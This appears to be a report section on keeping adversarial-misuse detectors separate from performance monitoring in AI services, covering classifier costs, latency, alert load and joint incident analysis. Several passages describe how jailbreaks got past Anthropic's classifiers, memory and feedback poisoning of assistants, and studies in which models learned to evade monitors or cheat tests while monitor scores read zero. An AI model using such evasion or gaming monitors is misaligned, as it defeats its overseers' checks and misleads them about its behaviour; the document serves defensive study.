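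### The rule for nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineering has a more direct rule. A reactor's control system adjusts the plant to keep it running as intended. Its protection system shuts the reactor down if a measurement, such as pressure, crosses a safety limit. U.S. nuclear regulations (General Design Criterion 24) require the two systems to be separate enough that the protection system still meets its reliability requirements when a control component or a shared component fails.

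The rule allows some sharing. Suppose a reactor has four pressure sensors, the protection system shuts it down when any two read too high, and the control system uses one of the same sensors. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system lets the pressure rise. If another sensor also fails, the remaining two can still trigger a shutdown. With only three sensors, the same two failures would leave one working sensor, and the reactor would keep running.

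The protected model and its performance monitor resemble the control system, because engineers use them to keep a service working well. The adversarial detector resembles the protection system. The nuclear rule supports giving the detector telemetry that stays reliable if a shared log or collector fails. NIST gives a similar example from aviation, in which putting passenger entertainment on a separate network makes the aircraft's command and control functions more trustworthy.

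The comparison with a reactor is weaker for a detector that learns. Engineers set a reactor's pressure limit by studying what the plant can withstand, so a week of high pressure doesn't change the limit. A detector that updates on recent traffic can shift its limit after a week of unusual traffic and start treating that traffic as normal. Separate sensors and wiring wouldn't prevent this, so the data the detector learns from must also be kept separate from the traffic it judges.

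The nuclear rule specifies how much of the protection system must survive the loss of a shared component, but it gives no comparable guarantee when all the components work properly and an attacker has chosen what they measure.

A protection system can also respond to danger by shutting the reactor down, which is expensive but usually safe. The hypothetical service's detector raises 9,990 false alarms a day, so its operators can't shut the service down for every alarm. They have to decide which alarms justify blocking a request, suspending an account or calling an investigator, and an attacker can exploit those decisions even if the detector is completely isolated.

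## What does separation cost in computing and delay?

The main added costs of running a separate adversarial detector are computing, collecting and storing a second set of data, labels for training and testing, and staff. Researchers have measured the computing in detail. For the other three, papers on language model safeguards tend to report quantities, such as numbers of labels or hours of testing, rather than prices.

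Most of the computing figures come from language models, where the detector is often a language model too. The ratios would be very different for a small protected model, such as one that scores loan applications.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

The main measured case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate training examples from it, and used these to train two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the model's answer as it was being written and could stop it partway.

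A version that covered only chemical weapons added an estimated 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on costs per *token* (a word or piece of a word). On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It blocked 95% of automatically generated jailbreaks, while the model alone blocked 14%.

An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The human testing results and the 23.7% figure therefore come from different systems.

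Attackers later got around the pair of classifiers by scattering a harmful request across computer code or by telling the model to use harmless code words in its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a single *exchange classifier* that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing than the pair.

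### Screening everything with a cheap probe

A *cascade* reduces this cost by using a cheap detector on all traffic and sending only suspicious requests to an expensive one. The average cost per request is

cost = c1 + e·c2

where *c1* is the cost of the first detector, *c2* is the cost of the second, and *e* is the share of requests that the first one escalates. The formula assumes that escalated requests are no longer or shorter than average.

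In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, both detectors were separate language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With *c2* set to 1, the total compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first detector accounts for 77% of that, so reducing its compute was the obvious next step.

They replaced it with a probe that reads the protected model's internal states. The protected model computes those states anyway, so the probe only multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so with *c1* close to zero, the computing load is about 0.055.

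| System | Cost by the formula | Reported computing, first system = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | | 150% |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a language model | 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 | 3.5% |

The formula predicts that the probe reduced the cascade's computation by a factor of 7.9, and the reported figures give the same ratio. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. A factor of about 18 comes from escalating only 5.5% of traffic, and the rest comes from newer models and a more efficient pipeline.

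Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that its system would add roughly 1% more computing if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The same detector would add a larger percentage if the protected model needed less computing.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the earlier cascade 0.036%, both slightly less than the new system.

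Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours *red-teaming* the new system, or trying to break it to test it. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found no attack that worked on all eight.

Testers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the first system. At that rate, they would find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. These counts are not evidence that the system that uses less computing is weaker, but they are too small to show that it is stronger.

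### Why a probe and a separate classifier work well together

Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different detectors scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe and a separate classifier ranked the exchanges less alike than two separate classifiers did. A weighted average of the probe's and a separate classifier's scores let fewer attacks through than a combination of two separate classifiers, although the probe needs almost no extra computing. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

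Using one shared detector and one separate detector can work better than using two separate ones, which complicates the case for model separation. The two separate classifiers didn't use Claude's internal states, but they were trained similarly and tended to make similar mistakes. The probe added more new information, even though it depends completely on the protected model.

The mixture keeps the probe's weaknesses, because model updates and attacks that distort the internal states can still make its score less accurate. The stored exchanges came from people attacking other systems, so they can't be used to measure how well the two detectors together would resist someone trying to fool both.

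A cascade also loses some of the protection of having two detectors. If the probe at the hypothetical service escalates 950 of the 1,000 daily attacks, the other 50 never reach the second detector. Operators could look for missed attacks by sending the second detector a random 1% of the unescalated traffic. This would raise computing use only from 0.055 to about 0.064, but the sample would include just one missed attack every two days on average.

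### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested a different cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe accepts prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model.

Escalating about 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. By the formula, escalating 8% should cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash alone, so the second cascade must have escalated fewer prompts or cheaper ones. The error bars are wide, and the figures come from test sets rather than live traffic. Google has since put probes into production, partly on the basis of this work.

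Training a probe can take a lot of computing even when running it takes little. One standard design, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate to 1.3% but took 22 times the computing resources, because the internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' fast memory. A redesigned probe trained only on short prompts missed 3%.

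### What it costs not to share

The savings from a probe disappear if it runs on completely separate machines, because it then needs its own copy of the protected model.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that one probe added 4 milliseconds when it shared the protected model's computation and took 26 milliseconds by itself. Separate guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds. The gap between the probe's two times would probably be wider for a much larger protected model. Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparably capable language model to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

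Operators can instead move only the probe to separate hardware. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, using a large language model that ran on four graphics processors (GPUs) and served 64 users at once. When the probe shared those GPUs, the model's output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU for the probe, output fell by only 0.6%, but output per GPU was about 20% lower than with four GPUs and no probe.

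The fifth GPU provides some infrastructure separation but no model separation, because the probe still reads the protected model's internal states.

More thorough checking can take far more than 1% of computing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company has used up to 16% of total computing for safety reasoning in some launches. In areas such as biology, small classifiers first select the content that needs closer review.

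### Checking before, during or after the answer

A detector can check a prompt before the model answers, check the answer as the model writes it, or check a stored copy afterwards. Checking the prompt first can prevent harm completely, but every user has to wait.

Small guard models are quick on average. In *RealGuard* (2026), models with 1 to 8 billion parameters took 29 to 68 milliseconds to classify an input. Writing a readable explanation for auditors took another 218 to 245 milliseconds, so it makes sense to write explanations only for flagged requests, or to write them later.

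Average delay doesn't show how long the slowest checks take. One small detector in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median delay of 41 milliseconds, but 1% of requests took 326 milliseconds or longer. At the hypothetical service, that would be 10,000 requests a day.

Checking the prompt also can't reveal what the model will write. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a detector that checks answers sentence by sentence, and gives formulas for the delay. The paper's average answer has 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of about a sentence each, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. The table applies the formulas to a model that writes 50 tokens a second, assuming that users see only text that has passed a check.

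| When the check runs | Time until the first sentence appears | Time until the answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.20 seconds | 3.20 seconds |
| Once, after the whole answer | 3.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |
| After each sentence, while the model waits | 0.24 seconds | 3.78 seconds |
| After each sentence, while the model writes the next | 0.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |

Checking each sentence while the model writes the next is the best of these options for users. It works as long as the detector keeps up, which in this example means the model writes at most about 278 tokens a second.

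A detector can also check every token. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports about 2.3 milliseconds of extra delay per token on a model with 8 billion parameters, which would add about 0.37 seconds to a 160-token answer.

If the detector falls behind, operators have to choose between losing data and slowing the service. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long to run as the model took to write a token. When the software dropped data the probe couldn't process in time, the model kept its normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of the data. When the software made the model wait, the probe processed everything, but output fell by 53%. The test used a small, old model on a laptop, so the exact figures won't apply to a large service.

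An attacker could exploit either choice by flooding the detector, to hide an attack in the dropped data or to slow the service for everyone. Khatri's software also lets operators set a time limit for each check and choose what happens when a check exceeds it. Blocking the answer at that point is safer but gives an attacker another way to disrupt the service.

Some services show text before they finish checking it. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) call the resulting gap an exposure window in *Predict, Don't React*. Their detector is designed to shorten it by predicting whether an answer's likely continuations are harmful. In a test on 813 unsafe answers, it raised an alarm by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases, raised it later in 2.5%, and missed 4.9%. An alarm counted as on time could still come after a user had read most of that sentence.

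The system also has to stop an answer once the classifier flags it. During Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which made one tester's report initially look like a universal jailbreak.

### How many attacks get through during a delay

A detector that works from copies can only help operators stop later attacks, for example by blocking an account. The number of attacks that get through before the first response is

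attacks per minute × delay in minutes

The hypothetical service receives 1,000 attacks a day, or about 0.69 a minute.

| Delay before a response | Attacks that get through first |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.01 |
| 1 minute | 0.7 |
| 10 minutes | 7 |
| 1 hour | 42 |
| 1 day (a daily batch) | 1,000 |

These figures assume that attacks arrive evenly and that the first response stops all later attacks. A real attacker might send 50 requests in five minutes and leave, in which case a ten-minute delay would let all 50 through. The count also starts again whenever someone finds a new method or opens a new account.

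The delay includes all the time between the attack and the response, so if a detector finishes in 50 milliseconds but nobody looks at its alarm for ten minutes, the delay is still at least ten minutes.

A filter in front of the model reduces these numbers. If it blocks 900 of the 1,000 daily attacks, a ten-minute delay in the isolated detector lets through about 0.7 of the remaining 100. Even one may be too many when a single answer or payment could do serious damage.

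### Storage, labels and staff

A second copy of ordinary request logs needn't take much space. If each request and its prediction take up 10 kilobytes, the hypothetical service produces 10 gigabytes of logs a day, and a second copy adds another 10.

Internal states are much larger. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), the states from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took up 4 to 41 mebibytes, depending on text length. At a million requests a day, saving these states would take about 4 to 43 terabytes of storage daily. Capturing them caused no measurable delay when the model processed one request at a time, so storage is the main burden.

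Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute internal states during probe training than to save and reload them. This suggests storing the text and computing the states only when a training job needs them. Operators would also have to keep the matching version of the protected model.

The amount of labelling varies widely. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on just over a million labelled pieces of conversation, and detection was still improving at that size. A language model labelled each piece, using several calls. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts choose and label some of their examples. OpenAI notes in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat a slower model that reasons directly from a written policy.

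If an expert needs one minute per example, labeling 50,000 examples would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. Labeling with language models can be far cheaper, but the detector may then learn the language models' mistakes.

Testing also costs money. Anthropic paid outside testers $95,000 in its first red-teaming programme, and the maximum reward for a single attack later rose to $35,000.

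Reviewing alarms could easily cost more than any of this. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* does not measure the cost of human review, so it makes no claim about whether its monitors are worth deploying overall. At two minutes per alarm, the hypothetical service's 10,890 daily alarms would take roughly 363 hours to review, or about 45 eight-hour shifts every day. If the false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.05% and the detector still caught 900 attacks, there would be about 1,400 daily alarms, which would take about six shifts to review. Neither estimate includes the extra time an investigation takes when staff can't see the other pipeline's data.

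## What do operators lose sight of when the pipelines are separate?

Separation makes it harder for operators to recognise an attack that leaves part of its evidence in each pipeline. Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case for analysing all the evidence together, arguing that the usual defences for language-model applications each cover too little. Red-teaming is occasional and tests only the attacks that someone thought of. Filters run continuously, but each judges a single input, output or series of actions, and an attack can pass through several stages without looking suspicious at any of them.

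In one example, an attacker plants a false patient record in the long-term memory of an AI medical assistant. When a doctor later asks about a dose, the assistant consults that record and gives a dangerously wrong answer. A detector that scores requests has no reason to flag the doctor's harmless question. A performance monitor might record the wrong answer, but it could look like an ordinary mistake. To find the cause, an investigator has to trace the answer to the false record, and the record to whoever wrote it.

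Zhang and colleagues recommend logging every stage and tracing each incident back to its cause. They argue for this without testing a system, so they can't say how many more attacks joint monitoring would catch. Their argument also doesn't justify fully merging the detector and the performance monitor. Someone has to be able to read their records together, but the two can store those records separately and learn from different data.

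### Two threats with evidence on both sides

Two of the fourteen threat categories, live data poisoning and model drift, show the problem well. In live data poisoning, an attacker manipulates information that a running system learns from or looks up. Model drift is a gradual change in the system's behaviour, which can happen with or without an attacker.

| Threat | How it happens | Signals to check |
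|---|---|---|
| Live data poisoning | False ratings | Who sent each rating, sudden changes in one region, ratings at suspiciously regular intervals |
| Live data poisoning | Planted documents | Each document's source and signature, sudden additions to the search index, near-duplicates |
| Live data poisoning | False telemetry | Gaps between events sent and events received, one customer supplying most of the bad results, changes to the scoring rules |
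| Model drift | Changing requests | Distance between recent requests and a trusted baseline, sudden growth in one type of request |
| Model drift | Learning from feedback | Changes in reward scores, user satisfaction compared with compliance with the rules |
| Model drift | Changed documents, settings or suppliers | Index versions and refresh dates, approvals for new settings, updates to outside tools |

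In one poisoning example, a travel assistant learns from ratings which flight providers its users prefer. An attacker's bots give the assistant five stars whenever it picks an overpriced scam provider and one star when it picks an honest one. A performance monitor that tracks the average rating may record nothing unusual. The evidence is in who sent the ratings and when, and security staff are more likely to check those details.

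Another example is a coding assistant that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker reports false failures for a secure library and false successes for a malicious one, so the assistant starts recommending the malicious one. Because the false reports corrupt the performance data itself, a performance team that trusts the data would see a popular library doing well.

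Drift can also look like an attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a legal assistant that starts citing outdated cases because a faulty update has replaced much of its document index. Security staff could spend a long time looking for an intruder if they can't see when the index last changed.

False feedback appears under both threats, because an attacker can use it to cause drift. The best signal for it combines a measure from each pipeline. Suppose user satisfaction rises from 80% to 86% while the share of forbidden requests that the assistant refuses falls from 95% to 80%. The performance team sees only an improvement, and the security team sees only a fault in the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues consider a simultaneous rise in success and rule-breaking a strong sign of poisoned feedback. An ordinary update that made the assistant less cautious could have the same effect, so the pattern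 isn't proof.

Staff may not know which team to tell about such a problem. At workshops that Rao and colleagues held for their NIST report, one participant said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security flaw.

### One incident, two explanations

Suppose the hypothetical service from the first section receives 50,000 of its 1,000,000 daily requests from one region. On a normal day, the protected model gets 5% of the region's requests wrong, and the detector flags about 545 of the region's requests. One day, the model gets an extra 1,000 of the region's requests wrong, and the detector flags 500 of those. The correct answers happen to arrive the same day.

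| | Normal day | That day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the region | 2,500 | 3,500 | Up 40% |
| Alarms across the whole service | 10,890 | 11,390 | Up 5% |
| Requests in the region that are both wrong and flagged | About 27 | About 527 | About 20 times as many |

When separate teams keep their data in separate stores, each can find a reasonable explanation for the evidence it sees. For example, the performance team knows that a region has a public holiday, so it blames unusual customer behaviour for a change in the model's performance and schedules retraining on the new data. The security team updated the detector the day before and blames the update for a small rise in alarms. If an attack caused both changes, the retraining could teach the model to accept it.

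The third row is much harder to explain away, but only someone with access to both sets of records can calculate it. The normal figure of 27 assumes that errors and alarms are usually unrelated, so the model would get 5% of the 545 flagged requests wrong.

The overlap shows that the teams are probably looking at one event, but not whether it is an attack or drift. An attack is more likely if the 500 flagged requests came from 12 accounts opened last week, while drift is more likely if they came from hundreds of long-standing customers who had just installed a new version of the app. Telling which it is may require both the security team's account records and the performance team's version records.

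A single shared store would make this comparison easy, but an intruder who can edit it can mislead both teams at once. The intruder could change the recorded regions of the 1,000 requests so that they seem to come from all over the world. Measured accuracy in the original region would return to normal and the alarms would no longer cluster there, so a joint analysis would find nothing unusual there. If each team had its own store and the intruder could edit only one, the regions recorded for those requests would differ between the stores. Giving investigators read-only access to both stores allows the comparison and keeps this protection.

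An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, shows how easily staff can mistake a fault for an attack. On 18 November 2025, many websites went offline because of a failure that began in the company's Bot Management system. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* explains that this system uses a machine learning model to score bots. A change to database permissions produced a faulty file for the system. The file grew beyond the limit of the software that read it, and machines across the network crashed.

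Cloudflare staff at first suspected a flood of malicious traffic. According to Computer Weekly, they did so because the network seemed to recover briefly and because the company's status page, which runs outside its own infrastructure, also went down. The status page's failure was a coincidence. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that finding the faulty file took about two and a half hours and that the whole outage lasted about six.

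The attack-detection system had caused a performance failure, so an investigator needed to consider both kinds of problem from the start. These accounts don't suggest that separate teams or tools caused the delay. The status page also shows that independent evidence can mislead, because the page's independence made a shared cause seem more likely, which made the wrong explanation more convincing.

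### What the evidence on overload and diagnosis shows

Diagnosis often depends on finding related records in different tools. Bilal and colleagues write that the necessary information often exists but is hard to find because tools are fragmented and use inconsistent names. Participants in the NIST workshops also reported trouble with logging across distributed systems. Neither source measures how much time these problems add to diagnosis.

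Studies of security teams measure workload more often than the effect of using separate tools. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation for attacks, which received thousands of alerts a day. After automatic filtering, staff still had to handle hundreds manually, at 10 to 20 minutes each. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts, every day. In a sample of 596 alerts, over half were of a kind the centre had not seen before.

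According to a 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false alarms. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites these often-repeated figures.

Averages can hide the worst periods. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come from sudden surges in alerts. Suppose staff can review 1,500 alerts a day and normally receive 1,400. One day with 3,000 extra alerts leaves a backlog of 2,900, which takes another 29 days to clear.

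This is a reason to share records but keep the alarm queues separate. If the same staff also had to review 100 performance alarms a day, they would have no spare time and the backlog would never clear. Their decisions might also get worse. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue as including a decline in analysts' accuracy over a shift.

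None of these studies isolates the effect of separating adversarial detection from performance monitoring, so it is unknown how much separation slows diagnosis or makes it less accurate. Researchers could measure this by giving similar teams the same simulated incidents, letting only some of them read the other pipeline's records, and comparing how long the teams take and how often they choose the wrong cause.

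### Sharing records without sharing what the models learn

Operators can regain much of the combined view by having people compare records from the two pipelines, while each pipeline keeps its own training data, thresholds and release decisions. Each form of sharing still reduces the isolation somewhat.

| What the pipelines share | What staff gain | What an attacker or insider could learn |
|---|---|---|
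| Read-only access | They can compare the two stores | Customers' private data, and which attacks the detector misses |
| Request identifiers | They can match an alarm to the exact prediction | Which records in the two stores belong to the same person |
| Synchronised clocks | They can put events in order | Who made a request, or how the model works, from exact times |
| Delayed or aggregated alarm counts | The performance team sees unusual activity without the details | Whether test attacks raised the count |
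| A joint incident process | Both teams check the same explanations | What investigators know and plan to do |

Read-only access to logs can still expose sensitive data, because logs often contain more than investigators need. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They recommend masking such fields before storage, tracking how many the system masks, and recording who opens logs and dashboards. Read-only access also doesn't stop an engineer from copying the detector's records into the performance team's next training set, so operators need a separate rule that people may use the records for investigation but not for training.

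The gateway can give each request an identifier that both stores keep. Customers should see only random identifiers, because consecutive numbers would reveal how much traffic the service receives. The clocks need to agree closely because the hypothetical service receives about 3,500 requests every five minutes. They can still use separate time sources if software regularly compares them.

Exact times can also be sensitive. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details in incident reports could help outsiders identify users, even if the identifier itself reveals nothing about them. Zhang and colleagues add that attackers can infer facts about a model's design from small differences in how quickly it starts to answer, so precise timings should stay inside the system.

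A daily alarm count for a whole region reveals little about individual attacks. The example region has about 545 alarms on a normal day, and chance alone often moves that number by 23 or more, so an insider who sent 20 test attacks couldn't reliably tell from the daily total how many the detector had flagged. They could tell almost exactly from an hourly count for a customer who normally triggers no alarms. To limit this, operators can set a minimum group size and delay the figures. But yesterday's total is little help with a fault that began this morning, so the incident process should let a named person release exact figures sooner.

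The detection and monitoring teams could agree to open a joint investigation whenever accuracy falls and alarms rise in the same region within a day. One person from each team would build a shared timeline and treat both an attack and an ordinary fault as possible until the evidence rules one out. They would pause retraining and threshold changes in the meantime, and any labels from the investigation would go through the update gate like other new data. An attacker might cause a fault to make staff open up access, so emergency permissions should expire automatically. The investigators' messages also need protection from anyone who may be involved.

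Operators can also miss things on a shared dashboard. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that when several AI agents work together, there may be no single view that shows everything they do, and that combined dashboards can give a harmless file read the same prominence as a powerful system command. Both warnings come from a list of threats that the researchers drew up with the help of generative AI, and neither is a measure of how common the problem is.

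### When the alarm count becomes a target

Once the performance team can see alarm counts, managers may treat a low count as an achievement. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable when people are under pressure to improve it.

Suppose managers at the hypothetical service ask for about 30% fewer alarms. The security team raises the detector's threshold, which cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.7% and the detection rate from 90% to 70%.

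| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Daily alarms | 10,890 | 7,693 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Missed attacks | 100 | 300 |

The team has nearly met its target, and a larger share of its alarms are real. A dashboard with only the first two rows would show both improvements but not that three times as many attacks now get through.

Training can cause the same problem. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that when training penalises a language model for behaviour that a monitor flags, the model can learn to evade the monitor and continue the behaviour. Engineers could unintentionally create a weaker form of this pressure, for example by repeatedly choosing the new version of the protected model that triggers the fewest alarms.

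A low monitor score after such training is weak evidence of how the model behaves. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a small language model on programming tasks where it could cheat by writing code that passed only the visible test. In six runs with two related monitors, the median monitor score always ended at zero, but the share of cheating answers ranged from 9% to 94%. Zhou and Tao measured the cheating with extra tests not used in the training reward, and they conclude that a separate check of this kind is necessary.

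For a deployed detector, the equivalent check is a set of hidden test attacks, like the canaries described earlier. If the team at the hypothetical service ran 200 realistic test attacks before and after raising the threshold, the number caught would fall from about 180 to about 140. Managers who saw that figure next to the alarm count would know that there were fewer alarms because the detector had become weaker. Someone outside the team should choose the attacks and replace them regularly, because otherwise the team could tune the detector to catch the test attacks and little else.
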